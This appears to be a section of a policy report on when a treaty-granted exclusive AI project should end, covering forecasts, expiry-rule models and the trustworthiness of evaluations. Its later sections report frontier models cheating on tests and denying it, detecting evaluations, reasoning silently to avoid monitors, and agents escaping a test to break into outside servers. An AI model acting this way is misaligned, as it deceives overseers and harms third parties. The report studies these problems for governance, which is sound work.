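Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has changed a great deal since 2024. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, is the ninth version in less than three years. Since version 3.0, in February 2026, the company has committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. For the industry as a whole, Anthropic now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe, in place of the fixed safety levels it used before. Its reason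 is that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Under one of its new thresholds, Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles its pace and automation is a plausible cause. In the company's example, normal progress is a ninefold gain in a year, so the doubled pace is an 81-fold gain. A doubling of pace would be a useful trigger for an early review of an exclusive right, because a date chosen years earlier is most misleading when progress suddenly accelerates. But inspectors would need access to the project's internal measurements to detect it.

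Anthropic could revise its triggers so often because it did not need anyone else's consent. The parties to a treaty would have to negotiate every change. They could avoid some of these negotiations by letting a technical body adjust the triggers for reviews, while the treaty fixed the rule for ending the right.

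## How far a fixed date can miss

Any date in a treaty that grants an exclusive right, whether used alone or combined with a capability milestone, depends on the drafters' guess about how many years will pass before open development is safe. Almost nobody forecasts that, but many people forecast when AI will reach some level of ability, and their central dates for roughly similar milestones run from 2027 to 2050.

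### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

The most distant dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) from 20 April to 11 May. Respondents estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost at most five times as much as human labour.

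The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the milestone arrives this century. Assuming it does, the median expert put the chance of arrival at 25 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80 percent chance of arrival this century, with even odds by 2047 if it arrives. After accounting for the 20 percent chance that it does not, the experts' date for even odds is closer to 2057.

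The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. Its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows progress by much.

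About 1,900 people have predicted when developers will announce the "first general AI system" on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone. In mid to late 2026, their median was 8 November 2030, with quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036.

So the middle half of the Metaculus distribution ends before the middle half of the expert panel's begins. Definitions explain part of the gap, since the panel's milestone covers every mainly non-physical occupation and most of the panel must agree that it has arrived. But experts also disagree when they answer identical questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same panel, attributed the variation in experts' forecasts about equally to disagreement between experts and to each expert's own uncertainty. Recruiting more experts would therefore not give drafters a much firmer date.

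### How far the same forecasters have moved

Between the summer of 2024 and April 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an explosion in AI capability from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. A year later, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for an AI that fully automates coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

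Less than three months later, they changed their minds. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this by November below 4 percent. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 percent. These forecasts concern different milestones, so their dates can't be read as a single series, but a treaty based on the group's best judgment in August would have looked badly out of date by mid-November.

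Metaculus forecasts have also moved back and forth. An early copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* had a median of January 2032, and a later one had April 2030. By February 2026 the median was April 2033, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and within months it had moved earlier, to November 2030. Metaculus' forecasts for a weaker kind of general AI, roughly one that can do what a typical college graduate finds easy, moved much further. The Decoder reported in about July 2023 that the expected date had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in roughly a year. January 2026 has now passed, and the current median is September 2027.

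The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has been steadier, though a steady forecast can still be wrong. Over nine months, 74 percent of the experts and superforecasters who answered twice kept their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 within one point on a ten-level scale. But the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 80 percent of software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported a model at 3.1 hours.

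Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts, including his own, against the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

The 2027 date may still be wrong. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's report is about automating AI research, and that AI might still need data from outside the laboratory to become superhuman at everything else. He also doubts how much of the speed-up comes from AI, because Anthropic has probably been giving its researchers much more compute for experiments. He finds it hard to believe that Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models, as some estimates of AI's effect would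 imply. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes AI will take longer than this, or if it has no fallback in case AI does. A treaty with one fixed date usually has one of these faults.

The forecasts also describe a world without an exclusive project. Since August the AI Futures Project has assumed progress as fast as technically feasible, and Metaculus forecasters give only an 11 percent chance that the first AGI will come from a group inside a government project. A cautious monopoly would presumably reach the same milestones later.

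### The missing forecast of safety

All these dates concern capability, but an exclusive right should end when open development is safe. The closest thing to a public forecast of that is two small questions about alignment.

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* concerns the alignment of superintelligence and has a deadline of 30 June 2027. The 218 forecasters put the chance at 1 percent. This is good evidence that they do not expect a solution within months, but a drafter cannot use it to judge whether one is likely by 2035 or 2045. An announcement by one company would also be weak evidence that anyone had solved the problem.

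The other is Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025), which concerns how many of those experts will think that the methods available by then are good enough. In an early copy, the median of 25 forecasters was about 30 percent, and a later estimate was just under 20 percent. If the later estimate is right, about four in five experts will still think the methods inadequate in 2029, and a treaty that waited for nine in ten to be satisfied would be far from meeting its condition. The forecast has moved in the opposite direction from most recent capability forecasts, so it is risky to derive an expiry date from an expected date for AGI.

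Drafters therefore have only judgments to rely on, such as Kokotajlo's guess that human researchers working alone would need more than a decade to solve alignment. That guess doesn't account for misuse or careless competitors.

### A worked illustration

An example with invented numbers shows how this uncertainty affects a fixed term. Let X be the number of years from signing until open development is safe, and suppose that X is lognormally distributed with a median of 10 and a log standard deviation of 1. There is then about a two-thirds chance that open development becomes safe between 3.7 and 27 years after signing.

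For a term of T years, let d = ln(T / 10), and let Φ be the cumulative bell curve, which gives the chance of falling below a given value. Then

chance of early expiry = 1 − Φ(d), and
average overrun = T × Φ(d) − 16.5 × Φ(d − 1).

The mean of X is 16.5, well above the median because a few cases take very long. The average overrun counts an early expiry as zero years.

With a 15-year term, d is about 0.41, and the right expires too early 34 percent of the time and overruns by 5.3 years on average. Cutting the chance of early expiry to 10 percent would require a 36-year term, which would raise the average overrun to about 22 years.

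When the 15-year term ends too soon, it does so by more than 10 years in half of cases, and by about 20 years on average. A short extension would therefore seldom help. If open development is still unsafe in year 15, the chance that it becomes safe during the two-year extension that Finke suggests is only 13 percent. A five-year extension like New START's would raise this to 29 percent.

The best date depends on how bad the parties think early expiry is compared with overrun. If they want to minimise the total expected harm, 15 years is the right term only if one early expiry is as bad as about 27 years of overrun, and 36 years only if it is as bad as about 185. People who think early expiry could kill everyone may accept the higher figure, but an excluded government probably would not.

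The results also change a great deal with the assumptions:

| Median and log standard deviation | Early expiry of a 15-year term | Its average overrun | Term needed for 10% early expiry | Average overrun of that term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years, 1 | 34% | 5.3 years | 36 years | 22 years |
| 5 years, 1 | 14% | 8.5 years | 18 years | 11 years |
| 20 years, 1 | 61% | 2.5 years | 72 years | 45 years |
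| 10 years, 0.5 | 21% | 4.8 years | 19 years | 8 years |

In the last row, the parties have the same median but half the uncertainty, so a term about half as long gives them the same protection. This is the best argument for Finke's idea of signing a short agreement first and choosing the exit conditions later. It depends on forecasters learning something in the meantime, and the recent record of AI forecasts is not very encouraging.

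### Adding an imperfect safety test

Now suppose that judges review the evidence every year. If open development is safe, they always notice. If it is unsafe, they wrongly pass it 5 percent of the time, perhaps because the project hid a problem or the test missed one. A 5 percent error rate sounds low, but if open development remains unsafe for ten years and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is

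1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 percent.

If open development never becomes safe, a false pass is practically certain eventually, and it is more likely than not by the fourteenth review.

The same assumptions about X allow a comparison of the possible clauses. In the table, the date is 15 years except where stated.

| Rule for ending the right | Chance of opening the field while it is unsafe | Average overrun |
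|---|---|---|
| Date alone | 34% | 5.3 years |
| Date alone, 36 years | 10% | 22 years |
| Safety test alone | 43% | 0.3 years |
| Earlier of the date and a pass | 52% | 0.2 years |
| Later of the date and a pass | 25% | 5.4 years |
| Later of the date and a pass, with reviews starting in year 15 | 16% | 5.4 years |

Ending the exclusive right at the date or the milestone, whichever comes first, is the most dangerous option, because either a date set too early or a milestone wrongly judged to have been met is enough to let other developers in too soon. It almost eliminates the risk that the right lasts too long, so it would suit people who fear the monopoly more than the technology.

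Under the later-of clause, a mistake by the judges does no harm if open development becomes safe before year 15. But a false pass in year 3 would still count in year 15 unless someone noticed the error before then. Starting the reviews in year 15 prevents this and cuts the risk from 25 to 16 percent without adding to the overrun. To reach 16 percent with a date alone, the parties would need a term of about 27 years, which would overrun by about 14 years on average.

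A long-stop date at year 36 would guarantee that the monopoly ends and would raise the risk only from 16 to 18 percent, because by then open development has usually become safe or the judges have already wrongly approved it. The increase would be larger if there were a substantial chance that nobody ever solves the problem, which a lognormal distribution rules out.

Requiring two passes in a row would cut the ten-year chance of wrongful release from 40 percent to about 2 percent if each year's errors are independent. If the test has one flaw that repeats every year, the ten-year chance is only 5 percent even with a single pass, and requiring a second adds almost no protection. The table also assumes that the judges never fail a safe result. If they sometimes did, or if a member with a veto pretended to be unconvinced, the overruns under the later-of clause would be longer.

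### Fixing the risk or fixing the delay

When safety arrives depends partly on how much safety research people do and how well that research works, but the illustration treats it as a matter of luck. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats the productivity of safety research as the unknown. The paper, by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models one frontier laboratory going from automated coding to top-expert AI, which takes 18 months at full speed. The numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which full speed carries a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI.

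A regulator promises to keep the danger in any month under a risk ceiling. It also sets a deadline, promising that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the laboratory. In a treaty, a safety condition resembles the risk ceiling and a fixed date resembles the deadline.

In the model, the danger at any moment is

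hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of running a model at the current level of ability for a month, k is the danger of each further step in ability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Both h and k rise as models improve. Each addition of 0.69 to S halves the hazard for current and all later models.

Gan then works out how long the laboratory needs to keep the first promise:

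1. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, so safety research must reduce the hazard by a factor of about 57, or 5.8 halvings.
2. If the laboratory put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months at the productivity that Gan fitted to the example.
3. The whole reduction therefore takes at least 17.2 months.
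4. The deadline allows 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 17.2 / 30, or 0.57, times as productive as the fitted value, no policy can keep both promises.

The minimum time is 17.2 months divided by productivity, so it doubles when productivity halves. For the fixed-date option, Gan's equation covers a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share of compute. Full speed carries a 75 percent risk in every row of the table.

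| Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe after a fixed 12-month pause | Minimum time to reach the final milestone under the fixed risk ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 40% | 17 months |
| Half | 57% | 34 months |
| A quarter | 67% | 69 months |

If the regulator fixes the delay, less productive research raises the risk. Fixing the risk instead lengthens the delay to at least 16 months, compared with full-speed development, at half the fitted productivity and at least 51 months at a quarter, both past the 12-month deadline. No laboratory could achieve even these minimums, because they leave no compute for building the models. Gan chose the risk ceiling so that, even at the fitted productivity, a laboratory that slowed just enough to obey it would use the whole 12 months.

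To find out what a laboratory could promise, Gan constructs a policy called "learn-then-replay." For the first 12 months, the laboratory does only safety research. It then develops its models exactly as it would have at full speed, but a year later. By then its compute has quadrupled, so development that would have taken half of its compute takes only an eighth, and the laboratory uses the other seven-eighths for safety research. Customers get nothing until month 30.

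This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The requirement is higher than 0.57 mostly because developing new models adds danger, so the laboratory needs one more halving. Between 0.57 and 0.69, the model does not show whether any policy would work. At 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. At the fitted productivity, they lose 4.1 percent under a version with 7.5 months of learning.

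A ceiling on the monthly hazard can still allow a high total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 in each of 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. The total under Gan's policy is much lower because the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end. A safety condition for an exclusive right should therefore limit total risk as well as monthly risk.

### How much rests on Gan's assumptions

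The fitted productivity is based on a guess by the AI Futures Project that strict regulation could cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan represented that regulation as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to achieve that reduction. A regulator would need evidence that true productivity is at least 0.57 times the fitted value, and nobody knows how to measure it.

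The 0.57 stays the same if the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the minimum time would fall from 17.2 months to about 10.5, and productivity of 0.35 might be enough. So people who think AI is less dangerous would find it easier to promise both a date and a fixed level of safety.

The learning year also works well only if lessons from early models still protect later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless, learn-then-replay would need more than the fitted productivity, and the laboratory might do better to learn later, on stronger models. Gan finds that a 12-month pause should start immediately under the basic assumptions, but after about nine months if safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve and half of the earlier knowledge fades. With the usual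 amount of safety research, however, from about month 16 of the 18 a further month of delay adds more danger than it removes, because the existing model is already so dangerous to run.

Fixing a rule in advance may do little harm in itself. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), tests rules that give safety research a constant share of compute. A regulator who has to choose the share before knowing how productive the research is loses little, unless safety research also makes the models more capable. But such a rule stays in force, while an exclusive right with a fixed end date gives no protection after that date.

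Gan's model leaves out much of what matters for exclusivity. It assumes that the laboratory follows the rule and that outside assessors can measure the hazard. It represents the rival only as a deadline, although another of Gan's papers models agreements between countries. The only danger it includes is loss of control, which ends when top-expert AI arrives. Governments can therefore use the model to help decide how fast the project should go, but not to decide when it would be safe to let careless competitors or criminals develop frontier AI.

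### Weitzman's comparison

Gan connects the choice to a 1974 comparison of prices and quantities by the economist Martin Weitzman. A government that wants to reduce pollution can tax it, which fixes the cost of each tonne and leaves the amount uncertain. It can also cap the amount and leave the cost uncertain. It must choose before it knows how expensive it is for companies to clean up. In Weitzman's model, the advantage of the tax over the cap is

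σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²),

where σ² measures the uncertainty about the cost of cleaning up. C″ is how quickly the cost of each further tonne rises, and B″, which is negative, is how quickly the benefit of each further tonne falls. If the benefit changes faster than the cost, the result is negative and the cap is better. This is the case when a little too much pollution would do severe damage. More uncertainty makes the right choice more valuable, but it does not change which choice is right.

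Applied loosely to an exclusive right, the lesson is that a treaty should fix either the end date or the level of risk, whichever would do more harm if it were wrong. If each extra year of monopoly does about the same harm while a small increase in risk could be disastrous, the treaty should fix the risk and let the end date vary. If MacAskill and Hadshar are right that a project could become too powerful to remove, delay does modest harm at first and then enormous harm, so the treaty should fix an end date before the project becomes that powerful.

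The formula does not apply directly to an expiry date. Weitzman assumed that the costs and benefits of each further tonne change smoothly, and that companies respond to a tax by weighing it against their own costs. An expiry date gives the project no reason to do more safety research, and it encourages outsiders to stockpile chips. The comparison can still help negotiators consider which error gets worse faster, as well as which is more likely.

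### Limits that change with the evidence

A regulator can also avoid committing to one date or one level of risk. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a company scaling up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad. People learn about the technology by using it on a larger scale and by waiting. Scaling up is risky because the company cannot reverse it, and waiting delays any benefits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it gives too little weight to harm to others or keeps too much of the gains.

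Under an adaptive speed limit, the regulator sets a maximum scale for each period based on what it has learned so far. The company may scale up to the limit without penalty but may not exceed it. To choose the limits, the regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge.

The paper proves two theorems:

- **Theorem 1.** The adaptive speed limit gives the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however its interests differ from society's within the model's assumptions. In the worst case the company knows nothing extra, and the regulator cannot do better than to run the technology itself. If a company that knows more chooses to go slower than the limit, society does at least as well.
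- **Theorem 2.** If the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. Under any other, there could come a point at which a different policy for the remaining periods would be at least as good in every case and better in some.

The second result applies to expiry dates. Suppose a treaty is due to open the field in 2040, and in 2039 the evidence shows that open development would be very dangerous. The parties would want to change the date, and developers who foresaw this would never have fully believed the date. A timetable fixed at signing matches the optimal speed limit only if the regulator expects to learn nothing useful after that.

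Koh and Sanguanmoo also account for safety research by assuming that a bad technology can become good over time, though more slowly if the company has already scaled it up. The two results still hold. For an exclusive right, they support raising the limit on outsiders in steps, each depending on the latest evidence. This resembles the stepped release on fixed days, except that the regulator could hold back a step.

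But the theorems concern a single company, and an exclusive right exists because many potential developers might race each other. The theorems also guarantee the best result in the worst case, which may not be the best on average. And the regulator in the model wants what is good for society and can enforce any limit it sets, whereas the members of an exclusive project would profit from keeping outsiders' limits low. A fixed date prevents the members from setting those limits, but it introduces the errors shown in the illustration.

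## Whether the measurements can be trusted

In the illustration of an imperfect safety test, the judges made honest mistakes. Under a real exclusive right, several governments and companies would gain a great deal from a wrong result, and the project would be best able to produce one.

### Who gains from an early or a late trigger

Suppose the right ends when AI reaches a stated capability. Most parties would have a clear preference about the timing, though each might sometimes want the opposite:

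| Party | Usually wants the trigger | Why | When it might want the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project | Late | It keeps its profits and its lead | The companies it hires would rather compete on their own |
| Its leading member | Late | In MacAskill's plan, the United States keeps day-to-day control | Its own companies would win an open race, and it could stop sharing the profits |
| Excluded companies | Early | They can enter the market | They are far behind and need time to catch up |
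| Excluded states | Early | They regain a say over the technology | They fear a race more than the monopoly, or like their share of the profits |

If the right ends when a safety condition is met instead, the project will usually want outsiders to fail the test. But it will also want governments to believe that its own systems are safe, so that it can keep building them. It can serve both interests by claiming that its methods are safe only in its own hands. Outsiders could not simply dismiss this claim, because it might be true.

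Finke mentions another source of leverage, which arises when signatories may relax an agreement only after a particular state joins a global project. That state can keep the agreement in force by staying out. An exclusive project has similar leverage over any milestone that only it can reach.

Excluded companies can lobby for an earlier end to the exclusive right, but the project, which benefits from delay, runs the frontier models, employs the people who understand them and keeps the records. A mistimed capability trigger is therefore more likely to come late than early.

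### Slowing down without lying

The easiest way for the project to prolong its exclusive right is to develop more slowly. In the earlier example, the largest run started at 10^27 FLOP and grew fivefold a year, so a right that ends with the first 10^29 FLOP run would last two years and ten months. If the project only doubled its largest run each year, the right would last six years and eight months.

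The project could also keep its training runs at 9 × 10^28 FLOP and improve its methods. If the methods improve threefold a year, then after two years a run of that size would match a run of about 8 × 10^29 FLOP using the old methods. The models would be well past the ability the founders had in mind, but the trigger would never be reached.

In these cases, all the project's reported figures would be correct, and its engineers could give a safety reason for each delay, often a valid one. An inspector could establish how much compute the project had used, but not whether it would have used more if its privileges had not depended on the amount.

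The project could also delay the trigger by choosing which capabilities to improve. If the trigger is the length of software tasks that AI can complete, the project might concentrate on medicine or weather forecasting for a few years, which the public would probably welcome. Or it could keep its best model for internal use, so a treaty would have to count unreleased models.

Excluded companies have fewer ways to influence the measurements because they are not allowed to train frontier models. They could still bring a benchmark trigger forward if the treaty counted any developer's score, since a fairly small model trained on one kind of problem can sometimes do very well on it.

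### Definitions and counting rules

Whoever writes the rules for scoring a test can change the result without changing the data. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests used for grading.

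METR worked out the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a treaty set its trigger at tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 170 working hours, the model would have met it only under the last rule. If the trigger were one working week, the model would have met it under the last two. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, partly because *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats anything above 16 hours as unreliable with METR's current tasks. METR had no stake in the choice of rule, but a project with a monopoly to protect could defend the standard method in good conscience,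 and an excluded company could reply that a model able to steal the answers is clearly very capable.

Small drafting errors can matter as much. Finke considers asking an expert council how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe over, say, the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. As he words the rule, the agreement would end if a catastrophe were substantially less likely with it in place, which would mean ending it when it was working. He presumably meant the reverse, but a party that preferred the literal reading could insist on it once the treaty was in force.

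Compute totals are similarly open to dispute. Suppose a project uses 7 × 10^26 FLOP on a model's main training run, 2 × 10^26 on further training and 3 × 10^26 on generating synthetic data. The total is 1.2 × 10^27, enough to end the right under a 10^27 trigger. The EU's AI Act counts the synthetic data, but Erben and colleagues would exclude it. Excluding it lowers the total to 9 × 10^26, and the right continues. The project could also lower the total by classifying some of the further training as a separate model. Developers have had little reason to do this so far, because crossing the existing thresholds mostly brings them paperwork.

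### Choosing the test and selecting the scores

Companies have had plenty of reason to seek high scores on public leaderboards. One of the best known, Chatbot Arena, has users pick the better of two anonymous answers to the same question. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

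Selection alone can raise a score substantially. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above the typical one. The lowest will be about as far below it, so an exclusive project that wanted a late trigger could test many versions the same way and report the worst. Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which came second, while the version the public could download ranked about thirtieth.

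A developer can also gain an advantage by funding a test. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and could see most of its problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch withheld a separate set from the company. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had to rely on its word, which a government excluded from developing frontier AI probably would not do.

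### Training on the answers

Test questions often get into training data by accident because developers collect so much of the internet. A model may then remember an answer that it could not have worked out. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) tested for this in a popular benchmark that asks models to fix real bugs in public software. Models saw only the description of each bug, not the code, and had to name the file that contained it. The best model was right 76 percent of the time on the benchmark and at most 53 percent of the time on similar software outside it, so some of its correct answers on the benchmark probably came from memory.

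A model can also raise its score by cheating during the test, without anyone at the company wanting it to. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had cheated on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) says that most of them would not admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report, gives cheating rates from 7.8 percent of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the testing software for answers. Reading the models' reasoning did not expose every case, so AISI's staff checked the published scores by hand.

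Memorised answers and cheating both inflate scores, which helps those who want a capability trigger to come early. This should worry the founders of an exclusive project if an inflated score would automatically open the field to others. But the project has more to gain from scores that are too low, which would delay the trigger.

### Underperformance and awareness of being tested

A model can score below its true ability on a test because its developer held it back or because it detected the test and behaved differently. From a low score alone, evaluators can't tell whether either of these happened or the model really lacks the ability.

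Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. An inspector running such tests would get few results in which the model had not raised that possibility.

A model may consider whether it is being tested without acting on the thought. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring whether it acts, because its researchers examined the model's internal workings as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying little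 about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

Evaluators disagree about what good results mean. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. This disagreement is central to a safety condition, since improved training would make the newer models safer, while awareness of the test may only make them harder to test.

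Inspectors have been able to read a model's reasoning to help them decide whether to trust a measurement, but this is becoming less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind AISI's December post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any steps, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. It also reports OpenAI's finding that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told that a monitor was watching.

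AISI sensibly recommends that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation. In a July 2026 test, Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

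A model that solves a hard problem has the ability to do so if inspectors rule out cheating and memorized answers, but a model that fails may still have that ability. A treaty should therefore give high scores much more weight than low ones, especially when the developer would prefer a low score.

### What evaluators may see and publish

A company need not lower a score if it can keep the evidence private. METR's reviews in 2026 show how much the terms of access vary:

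| Review | What METR could examine | What the company could block | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, a version without guardrails, its raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire | Conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information | METR did not change its conclusions |
| Anthropic's August risk report, October | Anthropic's internal report only | Publication of the review, or any part of it | Anthropic removed nothing |
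| AI's effect on research at Anthropic, November | Much more of the company's internal evidence | Any non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had been withheld | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative |

METR warned the public not to treat the June review as formal oversight. After the company commented on the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made only minor changes, such as clearer wording and some improvements to method.

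The heaviest redactions came with the best access, as one would expect, since evaluators with more access see more secrets. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic says it made the redactions because the information could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing.

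An exclusive project exists to keep other developers from reaching the frontier, so it could withhold almost any detail about how its models work on the grounds that it might help them. Even if the secrecy is justified, the excluded states would have to accept a finding that the milestone was still years away without seeing most of the evidence.

Evaluators also need employees who can talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Early reports, such as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), suggested that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three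 violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The company gave no details.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the three researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three researchers also fear that how OpenAI communicated about the firings has discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

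Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company must be able to punish real leaks, and its staff must be able to answer an evaluator's questions without guessing which answer will get them fired. The treaty could settle this in advance by listing what employees may tell inspectors and having an outside body hear the case whenever the project wants to dismiss someone for what they told them. These protections matter more under a monopoly, because a frontier researcher fired by the project has nowhere else to do the same work.

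### Picking the experts

If a panel decides whether AGI has arrived, the simplest way to influence its decision is to choose its members. Competent researchers already disagree about what AI will do, and their estimates of when differ by decades, so whoever appoints the panel can get the answer they want from people who sincerely believe it.

The signatories might also distrust an honest panel. In Finke's example, they care about unemployment while the experts are thinking about rogue AI. Finke thinks governments would be less willing to sign if the panel's decisions were binding, because they would see this as a limit on their sovereignty.

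The field is small, so personal ties are a problem even when nobody has picked the experts for their views. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

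METR's record is better than this suggests. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about the risk from automated AI research and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the size and framing of a staff survey Anthropic relied on, and thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR was therefore able to criticise Anthropic publicly despite their friendly relationship, but it still had no authority to make the company act on the criticism.

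### Argentina's inflation figures

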